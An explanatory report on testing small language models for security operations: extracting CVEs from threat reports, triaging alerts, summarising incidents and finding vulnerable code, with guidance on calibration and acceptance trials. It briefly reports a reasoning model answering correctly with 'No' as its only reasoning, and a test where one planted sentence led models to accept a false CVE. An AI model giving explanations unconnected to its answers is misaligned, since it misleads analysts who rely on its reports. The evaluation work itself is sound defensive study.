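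The 8-billion-parameter CyberPal scored 7 points higher than Qwen3-8B on Jaccard but 4 points lower on exact match, although Levi and colleagues describe their models as consistently better than the baselines. It evidently got more answers partly right and fewer completely right. That may suit an analyst who will read the report anyway, but not a tool that blocks whatever the model lists. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen's scores are so low that it must often have failed to give a usable answer, since ticking every option would almost certainly give a higher Jaccard score. Part of CyberPal's large gain at that size therefore comes from better formatting.

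### Deciding on a single alert

Alert triage often means choosing between a few actions, and a model can do this without writing anything. In *SecJev*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) present models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters that read the evidence, the question and the possible answers once, then give each answer a probability. They adapted Kev, a general decision model and an open-weight counterpart of Jev, which introduced this approach in September 2026.

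The model calculates one vector, q, from its internal state at the end of the prompt, and another, cₖ, from its state at the end of each possible answer. Each vector has 256 numbers. The score of answer k and its probability are

zₖ = (q · cₖ) / √256

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If "escalate" scores 2 and "close" scores 0, their probabilities are 88 and 12 percent.

Chen and colleagues trained and tested the models on 14 tasks, using data that included network traffic, logins and messages between vehicles. The 4-billion-parameter SecJev averaged 94.5 percent, compared with 67.9 for Kev at the same size and 62.9 for always giving the most common answer. SecJev scored 99.9 percent on tasks that state a rule and show all the evidence, such as deciding whether the number of login failures in the previous five minutes reaches a limit. It scored about 70 percent when judging from a short message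 history whether somebody had tampered with a vehicle's message.

The near-perfect scores are less useful than they look, because Chen and colleagues calculated the right answers to the rule-based questions with a program. An organisation that can write its rule as a program doesn't need a model to apply it. The model is more useful when the rule or the evidence is written in ordinary prose.

Most of the improvement also comes from the training, not from the unusual output. An ordinary language model that was given the same training and answers with a single token averaged 94.3 percent. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, it took 117 milliseconds to handle a short request, while SecJev took 109. A SOC can therefore get nearly the same speed from an ordinary small model by limiting it to a one-token answer.

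SecJev did better than the one-token model on traffic from a collection outside its training data, with four labelled examples in each prompt. It caught 94.6 percent of malicious connections and wrongly flagged 14.2 percent of harmless ones, compared with 30.8 percent for the one-token model. Half the connections in this test were malicious, a much higher share than on a real network. If 100 of 10,000 connections were malicious, SecJev would catch about 95 and also flag 1,406 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 16 would be right.

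### Summarising an incident

To write a summary, the model must read many alerts together. Stratosphere Laboratory, a research group in Prague, wants to summarize alerts from its intrusion detector, Slips, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. Its November 2026 measurements, in *Summarizing Security Alerts on a Raspberry Pi, Part 1*, show that the software used to run the model matters more than the choice of model, and that long prompts hurt some models much more than others.

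In the group's earlier *Research and analysis of performance of LLM on the Raspberry Pi 5*, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compressed to about half a byte per parameter, wrote 5.2 tokens per second with 3 billion parameters and 10 with 1.5 billion. In one test, the models had to classify about 5,000 tokens of network logs. Every 3-billion-parameter model failed because the task took about 15 minutes and the testing software timed out first.

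Stratosphere Laboratory aims to process each incident in 10 to 15 seconds and produce a summary of 150 to 300 tokens. At 10 tokens per second, writing even the shortest summary takes 15 seconds, and the model has to read the alerts first. The group therefore shortens the input, as it explains in *Network Event Summarization Dataset for Slips IDS*. A program replaces addresses, ports and other numbers with placeholders, then groups the events that look the same. For each group, it keeps the number of events, the time range and the first five different addresses or ports. This cut one incident with 4,604 events from about 50,000 tokens to 1,897.

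The shortening can remove important evidence. Connections to two different addresses on port 443 become the same pattern, so if an infected machine contacts thousands of ordinary websites and one attacker's server, the server's address may not be among the five given to the model. The shortening also removes the order of events, and so the evidence of which event led to another. A test that starts from the shortened text would miss these errors, so the test should start from the original alerts.

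In *Unified Fine-Tuned Model* (2026), Stratosphere Laboratory tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Slips incidents and had other language models judge the results. On 47 incidents it had not trained on, tuning raised the average score of its summaries from 3.4 to 5.2 out of 10. The untuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 4.6, GPT-4o 5.9 and GPT-4o-mini 6.9. On 67 incidents, the tuned model scored 18.3 out of 30 for explaining the cause, and GPT-4o scored 15.3. Both did poorly at assessing the risk, with 12.4 out of 30 for the tuned model and 12.0 for GPT-4o.

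Tuning clearly helped, and the compressed model takes up less than a gigabyte. But quality dropped on incidents with 2,000 or more events, whose shortened text comes close to the model's 4,096-token input limit. Most of the test incidents were malware, and the group considers its results on normal traffic unreliable. The results therefore don't show whether the model would describe a harmless incident as harmless, which matters because most alerts in a SOC are false alarms.

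### Following an investigation through the logs

In an investigation, each finding determines where the analyst looks next. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Microsoft, tests whether a model can follow such a chain through many kinds of security log. Detection rules written by experts connect related items in the logs to form a graph of the investigation. A language model then writes a question from two points on the graph, using one as the background and the other as the answer.

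Suppose the model is given an alert about a malicious attachment on a laptop and asked for the outside address to which a file server later sent data. It has to find out who opened the attachment, where else that account logged in, and what the file server contacted afterwards. A program can mark the final answer, and the graph shows the route to it, so a tester can see where the model went wrong. Wu and colleagues' method also works on new logs. It is better suited to questions with one definite answer than to judging whether the activity was an attack at all, which is often the most important question.

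Each step usually requires a search in the log system's own query language. CrowdStrike's tuned query writer scored 96 percent on the company's own systems, but another organisation's logs may use different field names. The safest test is to run the model's query and a specialist's query on the same saved logs and compare the events they return, because comparing the wording would penalise a correct query written differently.

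For example, if the specialist's query returns 50 events and the model's query returns 40, of which 38 are among the 50, the model's precision is 95 percent and its recall is 76 percent. The 12 missing events could include the intrusion, and the analyst would have no warning because the query ran without an error.

### Finding vulnerable files in source code

Cisco's Antares models search code repositories for vulnerable files. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes versions with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the smallest meant for phones and small devices. The model receives a CWE and its general description, and can run read-only commands to search the repository and open files. It then submits the files it considers vulnerable or reports that it found none.

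All three models start from IBM's Granite 4.0 models, which scored close to zero on the task. Security reasoning made up 71.5 percent of the examples for instruction tuning, records of models searching through code 15.4 percent, and research and general tasks the rest. Cisco also trained the models to form similar representations of command outputs that serve the same function, such as folder listings from two repositories. After instruction tuning, the smallest model scored 0.108 with this addition and 0.021 without it. The 3-billion-parameter model gained much less, scoring 0.198 with it and 0.164 without it.

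Cisco then trained the model on repositories with known vulnerabilities using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it had used for its reasoning model. The model could run up to 15 rounds of commands in each attempt. A program rewarded it for submitting the right files, using the tools correctly and looking at evidence before answering. The program also penalised it for submitting names of files that didn't exist.

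Vijay and colleagues tested the models on VLoc Bench, which has 500 tasks from 290 real repositories. They report no overlap between these tasks and the reinforcement learning data. Every model had 15 commands per task and no network access, and received no description of the particular flaw. The score is F1 over files. Suppose two files are vulnerable, and the model submits three, one of which is right. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so

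F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

| Model | F1 after instruction tuning | F1 after reinforcement learning | Final precision | Final recall | Files submitted per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares-350M | 0.108 | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.178 | 4.2 |
| Antares-1B | 0.188 | 0.209 | 0.262 | 0.224 | 3.0 |
| Antares-3B | 0.198 | 0.223 | 0.303 | 0.221 | 1.8 |

Reinforcement learning with the same rewards led the models to different strategies. The two smaller models came to use nearly nine in ten commands for searching, and submitted more files. The largest divided its commands more evenly between searching and reading, and submitted fewer files with higher precision. All three became more consistent from run to run.

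GPT-5.5 scored between 0.221 and 0.229 depending on its reasoning setting, so Antares-3B is level with it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, scored 0.186. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model three times the size of Antares-3B, scored 0.043, and the best rule-based code scanner, Semgrep, scored 0.086. The comparison somewhat favours Antares, which was trained with these tools and this command limit, while the general models were not. The results are still strong evidence that training on the exact job can make up for a very large difference in size. But Cisco has released only the two smaller models, so the scores for Antares-1B are more relevant to a buyer.

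Running all 500 tasks with Antares-3B on a rented H100 took 15 minutes and cost less than $1. With GPT-5.5, it took about 5 hours and cost $141. The difference matters if a company wants to scan its code after every change. But checking the results would take far longer than either run. Antares-3B submitted about 920 files over the 500 tasks, and if 70 percent were wrong, as its average precision suggests, developers would have to rule out about 640. At five minutes each, that would take 53 hours. GPT-5.5 has nearly the same precision, so developers would have to rule out a similar share of its files.

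The test also doesn't measure false alarms on safe code. VLoc Bench includes repaired versions of the repositories, where the correct answer is that the weakness is absent, but Vijay and colleagues didn't run that part. Every task they ran contained a vulnerability, and the training rewards discouraged giving up too early. After reinforcement learning, Antares-1B submitted no file in only 0.6 percent of tasks. The command-line tool for Antares can check a whole repository for many weakness types, most of which will be absent, and these results can't be used to estimate how often it would flag the absent ones.

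Security training can also make a model worse at writing code. Levi and colleagues used a program with 189 rules to check code written by the CyberPal models. The 8-billion-parameter model produced insecure code in 29 percent of its answers, compared with 20 percent for Qwen3-8B. The researchers point out that the Qwen chat model had further training for safer answers, while CyberPal started from the raw version. An analyst who asks CyberPal for a script should check it at least as carefully as one from a general model.

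### Length, steps and scattered evidence

Antares-3B averaged 0.223, but its scores varied widely between tasks. Vijay and colleagues divided the tasks into quarters by complexity, and Antares-3B scored 0.55 on the easiest quarter and below 0.04 on the hardest, which leaves an average of about 0.15 for the middle half. On the 20 repositories smaller than 100 kilobytes, Antares-3B scored 0.83, and it and Antares-1B beat every other model. On the 223 tasks with more than 10 megabytes of code, GPT-5.5 scored highest.

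Long inputs are harder for a model even when they fit within its limit, because they contain more things that look relevant. In a large repository, hundreds of files may build database queries, and only one may put unchecked user input into them. A search finds them all, and the model has to read the surrounding code to tell which is dangerous. A day's logs present the same problem, because an administrator's remote login looks much like an intruder's.

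Models have even more trouble when the evidence is scattered. Every model's score fell sharply when a vulnerability involved five or more files, because the models tended to find one file and miss the rest. The models also did 7 to 14 times better on Python and JavaScript packages than on Java projects built with Maven, which spread code over many nested folders. Antares found code injection, which leaves a distinctive pattern in one place, more easily than information exposure, which depends on where data travels. Severity made little difference, so a team can't assume the model will at least find the worst flaws.

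Extra steps help only if the model can use them well, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. Raising GPT-5.5's limit from 15 commands to 30 improved its score slightly, but a limit of 100 lowered it sharply because the model collected more candidates than it could sort out.

Small models therefore do best when the evidence is short, complete and in one place, and the answer takes one step. A team can often bring a task closer to these conditions by giving the model one folder instead of a whole repository, or data from the hour around an alert instead of the whole day. A person or a program then has to choose the folder or the hour, and if a program does, the test results should include its mistakes as well as the model's.

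### Building a private test from closed cases

A team can test models on its own closed cases, which contain its real log formats, machine names and false alarms, and which a model's developer is unlikely to have trained on. A few quick checks beforehand can rule out unsuitable models. *Research and Selection of LLM for small-device viability* describes how Stratosphere Laboratory did this for Slips, writing nine small tests of the abilities it needed and running them on ten models.

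The team should then draw cases at random rather than pick memorable ones, and include a larger share of real intrusions than analysts normally see. A set of 200 might have 40 intrusions and 160 false alarms. If the model escalates 36 of the 40 intrusions, its detection rate is 90 percent, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Even a model that escalates all 40 could be missing up to 7 percent of intrusions. To estimate how many false alarms the model would pass on each day, the team has to apply the error rates to the usual mix of alerts, not the test mix.

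For each case, the team saves a copy of what the analyst could see when making the decision, because logs expire and lists of malicious addresses change. The team also has to remove the final verdict, later notes and any ticket title such as "Confirmed phishing", or the input will give the model the answer.

The remaining evidence may not be enough to decide the case. Chen and colleagues had two reviewers answer 280 of the SecJev questions without seeing the labels. Both found the evidence sufficient for 179 of the 180 questions about stated rules and the outputs of software tools. For questions whose labels came from the original traffic, vehicle and other data, they agreed that it was sufficient in only 28 of 100. Closed cases can also lack the evidence that decided them, for example when an analyst settled the matter by phoning the user. A second analyst should therefore try to answer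 each case from the saved evidence alone. If the analyst can't, the expected answer becomes "not enough information", which is also worth testing.

A finished test item might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | An alert about a disguised PowerShell command on a finance laptop at 02:14, the programs that started it, the laptop's inventory record, and a change ticket for a new backup tool |
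| Question | Close or escalate, and which evidence decides it? |
| Expected answer | Close, because the ticket names the tool, the laptop and the time |
| Altered version | The same evidence without the change ticket |
| Expected answer to the altered version | Escalate |
| Notes for the analysis | 3,100 tokens, two steps, evidence from three systems |

The altered version exposes a model that closes every alert resembling a backup. The wording of the question can also affect results. When Chen and colleagues rephrased their questions, the 9-billion-parameter SecJev fell from 95 to 89 percent on one traffic task and rose from 88 to 95 percent on another, so the average hardly changed. Asking each question in two ways shows which answers depend on the phrasing.

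The team can turn its longer cases into chains of questions like those in ExCyTIn-Bench. The analyst who handled the case marks which finding led to which, and any two findings a few links apart make a question with a known answer. For source code, the team can use vulnerabilities it has already repaired. It gives the model the version from just before the repair to test whether it finds the flaw, and the version from just after to test whether it raises a false alarm.

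One phishing campaign can produce fifty almost identical tickets, of which the test needs only one or two. If the team also plans to tune the model, all cases from the same campaign or machine should go into either the training data or the test, so that the model isn't tested on cases much like those it was trained on.

The team should break down the results by length of evidence, number of steps and number of systems involved, because a good average may come entirely from short cases. It should also hold back about a third of the cases from the first round. Each time somebody adjusts the prompt to fix a wrong answer, the score on the cases already used becomes a little less reliable, so the unused cases provide a fair check before the model goes into service.

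## Deciding which answers an analyst may rely on

A model that passes a private test will still give some wrong answers, and the analyst will see them one at a time, mixed in with the right ones. Software can catch some of these mistakes. For the rest, the organisation has to decide in advance who checks an answer and what actions are allowed before that check.

### How the answers go wrong

Wrong identifiers are the easiest mistakes to catch. A language model can write a correctly formatted CVE number that has no record or belongs to a flaw in a different product. Software can expose both errors by looking up every CVE, CWE and ATT&CK number in an answer and showing the official title beside it. Outdated information is harder to notice. A model whose training text ends in December 2025 was not trained on any CVEs published in 2026, and it may repeat an early version of a record that has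 since changed, as Log4Shell's did.

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested models with and without the source text, using 350 reports on attacks by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. The reports average 3,009 words, whereas earlier studies with better results had used passages of 18 to 106 words. In one task, the model read a report and listed, among other things, the CVEs the attackers had exploited. In the other, it received only a group's name and description and had to list the CVEs from memory. The table shows the CVE results, in percent, for models given no worked examples or fine-tuning.

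| Model | Precision, reading the report | Recall, reading the report | Precision, from memory | Recall, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 | 87 | 10 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 90 | 13 | 13 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72 | 90 | 21 | 17 |

About four in five of the CVEs that the best model named from memory were wrong, even though the attacks were old enough to be in its training text. The two tasks differ, since one covers a single campaign and the other a group's whole history, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. All three models are large, and there is no reason to expect small models to do better, since they have less room to store facts.

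Fine-tuning made two of the models, GPT-4o and Mistral, worse at recall from memory, and afterwards neither named a single CVE correctly. This fits Cisco's warning about teaching facts through example answers. Mezzi and colleagues' results are more mixed than their broader conclusion that worked examples and fine-tuning do little to help. Examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 on CVEs in reports from 0.76 to 0.82, and fine-tuning raised Gemini's F1 on attack methods from 0.71 to 0.87.

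In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) repeated the reading task on the same collection with three newer models: two inexpensive hosted ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. On the test reports, the inexpensive models found 81 to 98 percent of the expected groups, CVEs and techniques, but only 6 to 34 percent of what they listed was in the answer key. GLM listed about 15 CVEs per report, and the key never had more than two. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on CVEs, with a precision of 5.7 percent. Qian compared every CVE a model listed with a key that contains only the main ones, so these figures don't mean that models have got worse since 2025.

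Qian also examined the extra items. In a weighted sample of 360, about 66 percent were background mentions, such as a CVE that the same group had used in an earlier attack. Another 20 percent were relevant but missing from the key, and only 1.2 percent had no support in the report. Language models did the labelling, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, models seem to invent items rarely when they have the document. A database lookup can't catch the more common mistake of including a background CVE, because the CVE is real, so the analyst needs to see the sentence it came from. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*. They blame evidence that is scattered, mixed together and constantly changing more than they blame invention.

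A fluent explanation can hide any of these errors, and can even contradict the answer it comes with. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, for the eight CVSS answers and the resulting score. Before fine-tuning, its score matched its own eight answers for only 3.4 percent of 2,000 CVEs. Using a program to calculate the score from those answers raised the share of correct severity labels from 20.8 to 43.5 percent, though the average error in the score grew. An explanation can also have little connection to the answer, as when Cisco's reasoning model for a time got questions right with "No" as its only reasoning.

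Quotations need checking too. Qian's models had to give evidence for each item, but a strict text comparison confirmed it for only 24 to 40 percent of items. Some of the mismatches were differences in wording, such as a model writing "Spearphishing Link" where the report had "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment". A tool can avoid this problem by copying the source sentence word for word and linking to its place in the report.

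### Asking the same question again

Mezzi and colleagues put each question to the models ten times, at temperature zero and with the same random seed, and the answers still differed. Average scores varied by at most 2 percentage points when the models read reports, and by up to 6 points when they answered from memory, with Gemini's recall on CVEs ranging from 19 to 25 percent.

Those ranges describe averages, which can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in each of two runs, as many as 60 answers could change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between runs. Such changes matter to an analyst who asks which CVE to patch, so a tester should count them.

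Repeating an extraction is also a way to find weak answers. Qian ran each extraction five times with some randomness and recorded how often each item came back. Among the 30 percent of group names that DeepSeek returned most consistently, 50 percent were right, compared with 32 percent of all its group names. For CVEs, precision was 17 to 19 percent among the most consistent answers and 5 to 6 percent overall, so more than four in five of even the most consistent answers were wrong.

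A model can also repeat the same mistake consistently. Qian added one sentence to each of 45 reports, linking an unrelated CVE to the attack. DeepSeek accepted the false CVE in 95.6 percent of cases and GLM in all of them. On average, the false CVE appeared in 89 percent of the repeated runs. Consistent answers show that the model reads the text the same way each time, but the text itself may be false.

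A second opinion from a different kind of model may add little. Dixit and colleagues compared a fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini with a simple classifier based on word counts, using 36,325 CVEs from 2024. On 61.3 percent of the CVEs both models got the severity label right, and on 24.2 percent both got it wrong. If they made the same mistake whenever both were wrong, the answers they agreed on would be right 72 percent of the time (61.3 / 85.5), compared with 69.9 percent for Phi alone. The true figure is higher if some of their mistakes differ, but both models tend to overrate severity, so many of their mistakes may be the same. Disagreement is more useful to an analyst because it means at least one model is wrong.

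### What retrieval improves

Giving a model the right document helps most when the model lacks a fact. In AthenaBench, for example, web search helped GPT-5 name attackers. Qian found that combining retrieval with step-by-step reasoning raised F1 for attack groups by up to 0.133 but changed F1 for CVEs by no more than 0.011.

The difference makes sense because background documents can show that two names belong to the same group, but CVE numbers are already standardized. The model has trouble deciding which of the 15 CVEs in a report the attackers used this time, and another document about those CVEs doesn't show that.

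Nobody has measured well how small models respond when retrieval doesn't supply the right document. A team that plans to use retrieval should run the same questions with the right document, with no document, and with a plausible document about something else. The last two runs show whether the model reports that the information is missing or answers from memory.

### Confidence, coverage and accuracy

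A tool can attach a confidence score to each answer and send low-confidence answers to someone else. The score can come from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, the share of repeated runs that agree, or the confidence the model states when prompted. Local models have an advantage because the organisation can read their token probabilities directly. Mezzi and colleagues could get these probabilities from only one of their three hosted models, and the hosting services Qian used removed them.

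Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The tester sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and a perfect ECE is 0. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 95 percent, and 48 of those 60 (80 percent) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70 percent, and 26 (65 percent) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

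Mezzi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.28 for GPT-4o on CVEs in reports and 0.16 on group names. After fine-tuning, its ECE on CVEs from memory was 0.91, which means it was almost certain of answers that were nearly all wrong. Asking a model for its confidence also worked badly in Qian's test. More than 97 percent of the stated figures were between 80 and 100, and the ECE on CVEs was 0.84 to 0.94. Using the share of repeated runs that agreed as the confidence estimate gave a much lower ECE of 0.16 to 0.21.

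A model can have a good ECE and still give confidence scores that don't help an analyst pick out the weak answers. For example, a model that is right 75 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 75 percent has an ECE of zero. A confidence threshold works only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Coverage is the share of answers that pass the threshold. The table shows the trade-off for an invented set of 1,000 answers, 750 of them right.

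| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted | Answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 250 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 85% | 120 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 94% | 30 | 500 |

The answers that fall short can go to an analyst or to a larger model. If c is the coverage, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is

c × (small model's accuracy on the answers it keeps) + (1 − c) × (larger model's accuracy on the cases it receives)

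With the threshold at 0.9 and a larger model that gets 75 percent of the remaining cases right, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 84.5 percent. Using the larger model's average accuracy on all cases would probably overstate this figure, because the cases it receives are likely to be harder than average for it too. The larger model also has to be better at the task. In root-cause mapping, GPT-5 did no better than Cisco's 8-billion-parameter model, so passing cases on would gain little. It would gain more for long reports and investigations with many steps.

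A threshold is valid only for the material the team set it on. When Qian moved to reports from 2022 to 2025, ranking answers by confidence still put the better ones first, but the old thresholds no longer fitted. Thresholds also differ by type of answer. In a simulation, checking the most consistent fifth of the CVEs recovered 96 percent of the right ones, while 11 of the first 13 group names in one ranking were wrong.

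### Ten thousand alerts and fifty attacks

Alerts need separate treatment because very few of them are real attacks. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 are real attacks. The model flags 95 percent of the real attacks (its sensitivity) and correctly marks 95 percent of the harmless alerts as harmless (its specificity).

| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
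| Flagged | 47.5 | 497.5 | 545 |
| Marked harmless | 2.5 | 9,452.5 | 9,455 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is 47.5 / 545, or about 9 percent, so about ten of every eleven flagged alerts are false alarms. The model also misses 2.5 attacks a day. Raising sensitivity to 99 percent would cut the misses to one every two days but leave precision at 9 percent. Raising specificity to 99 percent would instead increase precision to 32 percent. Overall accuracy does not reveal these errors, since the model scores 95 percent and a program that marked every alert harmless would score 99.5 percent.

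The rarity of attacks also makes confidence thresholds misleading. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026), an article based on data from the security company Intezer, suggests closing an alert automatically if the model puts the chance that it is harmless above 97 percent. In the example, 99.5 percent of alerts are harmless. A model that gave every alert a 99.5 percent chance of being harmless would be perfectly calibrated, but the rule would close every alert, including all 50 attacks. The rule for closing alerts should therefore limit the number of missed attacks.

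Good calibration also can't make up for poor evidence. The article reports that live memory scans following 82,000 alerts found about 2,600 infected machines, and that the security software had already marked 51 percent of those as dealt with. A model that reads "threat quarantined" will reasonably call the alert harmless. Intezer has a commercial interest in this figure because it sells deeper investigation of alerts, but any model that sees only a summary faces the same problem.

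A model that suggests an order for the queue is safer than one that closes alerts, because nobody looks for an alert once software has closed it. With a suggested order, the 545 flagged alerts go to the top and the 2.5 missed attacks stay in the queue, where an analyst may still reach them. A related alert an hour later can also move them up.

The advantage disappears if nobody reads the unflagged alerts, and random spot checks find missed attacks slowly. An analyst who opens 100 of the 9,455 unflagged alerts at random each day would find a missed attack about once every 38 days. It helps to choose some of the checks deliberately, such as alerts on important machines or those just below the cut-off.

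### What analysts do with the answers

Analysts mostly ask language models for explanations. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. About 31 percent of the queries were about commands, typically what a command does. Requests for help with writing made up 22 percent, and 11 percent of the queries concerned code and scripts. Only 4 percent were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

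In its statement *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), CSIRO, the Australian science agency that analysed the data, takes the 4 percent as a sign that analysts prefer evidence to verdicts. The study's set-up may explain part of that figure. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and the analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it was poorly placed to judge an alert. The analysts were volunteers, and one of them wrote about 600 of the queries. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were right or whether GPT-4 improved the analysts' work.

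Interviews are consistent with CSIRO's reading. Most of the 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. However, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together took less effort and were easier to read.

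Microsoft has run most of the trials that measure performance, on its own product, Security Copilot. The first, from 2023, tested a GPT-4 assistant with 149 novices. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the novices worked about 26 percent faster with it and were 7 percent more accurate. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports that IT administrators were 35 percent more accurate and took 30 percent less time with Copilot. Evidence from daily work is weaker. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), organisations that adopted Copilot resolved incidents 30 percent faster than a control group in the third month. That result barely reached statistical significance, and there was no clear effect in the two months before.

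The most informative trial for a team that wants to sort alerts is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono gave 167 professional analysts 25 emails each that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided, a second saw the verdict and explanation of Microsoft's agent, and a third received the emails in the order set by the agent, without knowing it. The agent was right about every email in the collection, so Bono introduced errors by swapping some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

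When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46 percent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17 percent of those working unaided. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the 46 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups did about equally badly, at 54 and 48 percent. The analysts kept checking the agent's malicious verdicts but were less careful with its harmless ones, even though Bono had told them that one in twenty of the harmless verdicts was wrong.

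Bono draws the opposite conclusion from the one above about closing alerts. Since analysts rarely overrule the agent when it calls an email harmless, he argues, they should see only the emails it calls malicious. Analysts working this way found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they skipped the other emails. But reaching 6.5 requires an agent that never errs. With 80 percent precision and recall, which Bono writes is close to Microsoft's own large-scale measurements, the gain is about fivefold.

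Bono's figures can also be used to estimate how many more malicious emails a team misses when analysts skip the ones the agent called harmless. If the agent catches 80 percent of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88 percent of those, the team finds 70 percent. If analysts also read the emails the agent called harmless, they catch 54 percent of the malicious ones among them, and the total rises to 81 percent. Unaided analysts found 79 percent, though Bono's own comparison of 70 with 79 percent, adjusted for experience, wasn't statistically significant. Missing the extra 11 percent may be acceptable for bulk phishing, where a missed email is one of many and other defences follow, but it is harder to justify for alerts about an intruder already inside the network.

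Only one of these experiments used a small model. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people without security expertise judged whether emails were phishing with help from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 24 people with some computer-science training judged network traffic with help from GPT-4. With help, people raised fewer false alarms on emails and missed fewer intrusions in the traffic. They tended to accept answers that sounded definite, right or wrong. Each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples with help, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

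The speed and accuracy gains from GPT-4 and Microsoft's products may not carry over to a small local model, which is likely to be wrong more often on difficult cases. Over-reliance probably will carry over, because it depends on how the answer looks and how much work it takes to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), even pathology experts reversed 67 of 560 assessments after seeing an AI's estimate, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong.

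A tool's design can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations made over-reliance worse in some settings but reduced it where checking the answer was much easier than doing the task. People also relied less on the AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A SOC tool can show the log line next to the claim it supports, make rejecting an answer as quick as accepting it, and hide the model's verdict on important alerts until the analyst has entered their own.

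### An acceptance procedure

The team should agree on error limits before it sees any results, and set them separately for each task, because a mistake does much more harm in some tasks than in others. The limits below are examples for the team to debate.

| Task | Permitted use of the answer | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a command | Analyst reads it next to the command | Serious errors in at most 5% of sampled answers |
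| Naming a CWE | Software fills in the field above a set confidence | A specialist rejects at most 10% of accepted labels |
| Scoring severity | Analyst sees a proposed score and the eight answers behind it | At most 5% of critical flaws rated lower |
| Listing the CVEs used in an attack | Analyst sees a shortlist with the source sentence for each | At most 5% of relevant CVEs missing |
| Sorting alerts | Software changes the order of the queue | At least 98% of real attacks in the top tenth |
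| Closing alerts | Software closes only named types, after a long period of sorting | At most 1 missed attack in 10,000 closed alerts |

Limits like these can rule out a model that scores well on average. Dixit and colleagues' fine-tuned Phi beat every simpler method they tried. However, it gave 23 percent of the NVD's critical flaws a lower rating, and fewer than half of the flaws it rated critical were critical in the NVD.

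The next step is a silent trial. For several weeks, the model processes live work while analysts work as usual, and the software stores the model's answers without showing them to anyone. A bad answer then does no harm, and the model can't influence the analysts' verdicts, which the team later compares with its answers. Those verdicts contain mistakes too, as the unaided analysts in Bono's trial showed, so a second analyst should review the cases where the model and the first analyst disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree.

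The length of the trial depends on how many real attacks it includes. If a model misses none of n attacks, the team can be 95 percent sure that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than 2 percent therefore takes 150 attacks without a miss. The SOC in the example would see that many in three days, but one with three real attacks a week would need almost a year. The slower SOC can add cases from its private test set and attacks staged by its own testers. Meeting the limit for closing alerts takes far more evidence, because showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 checked alerts without a miss. Many teams will never have that evidence and should use the model only to sort alerts.

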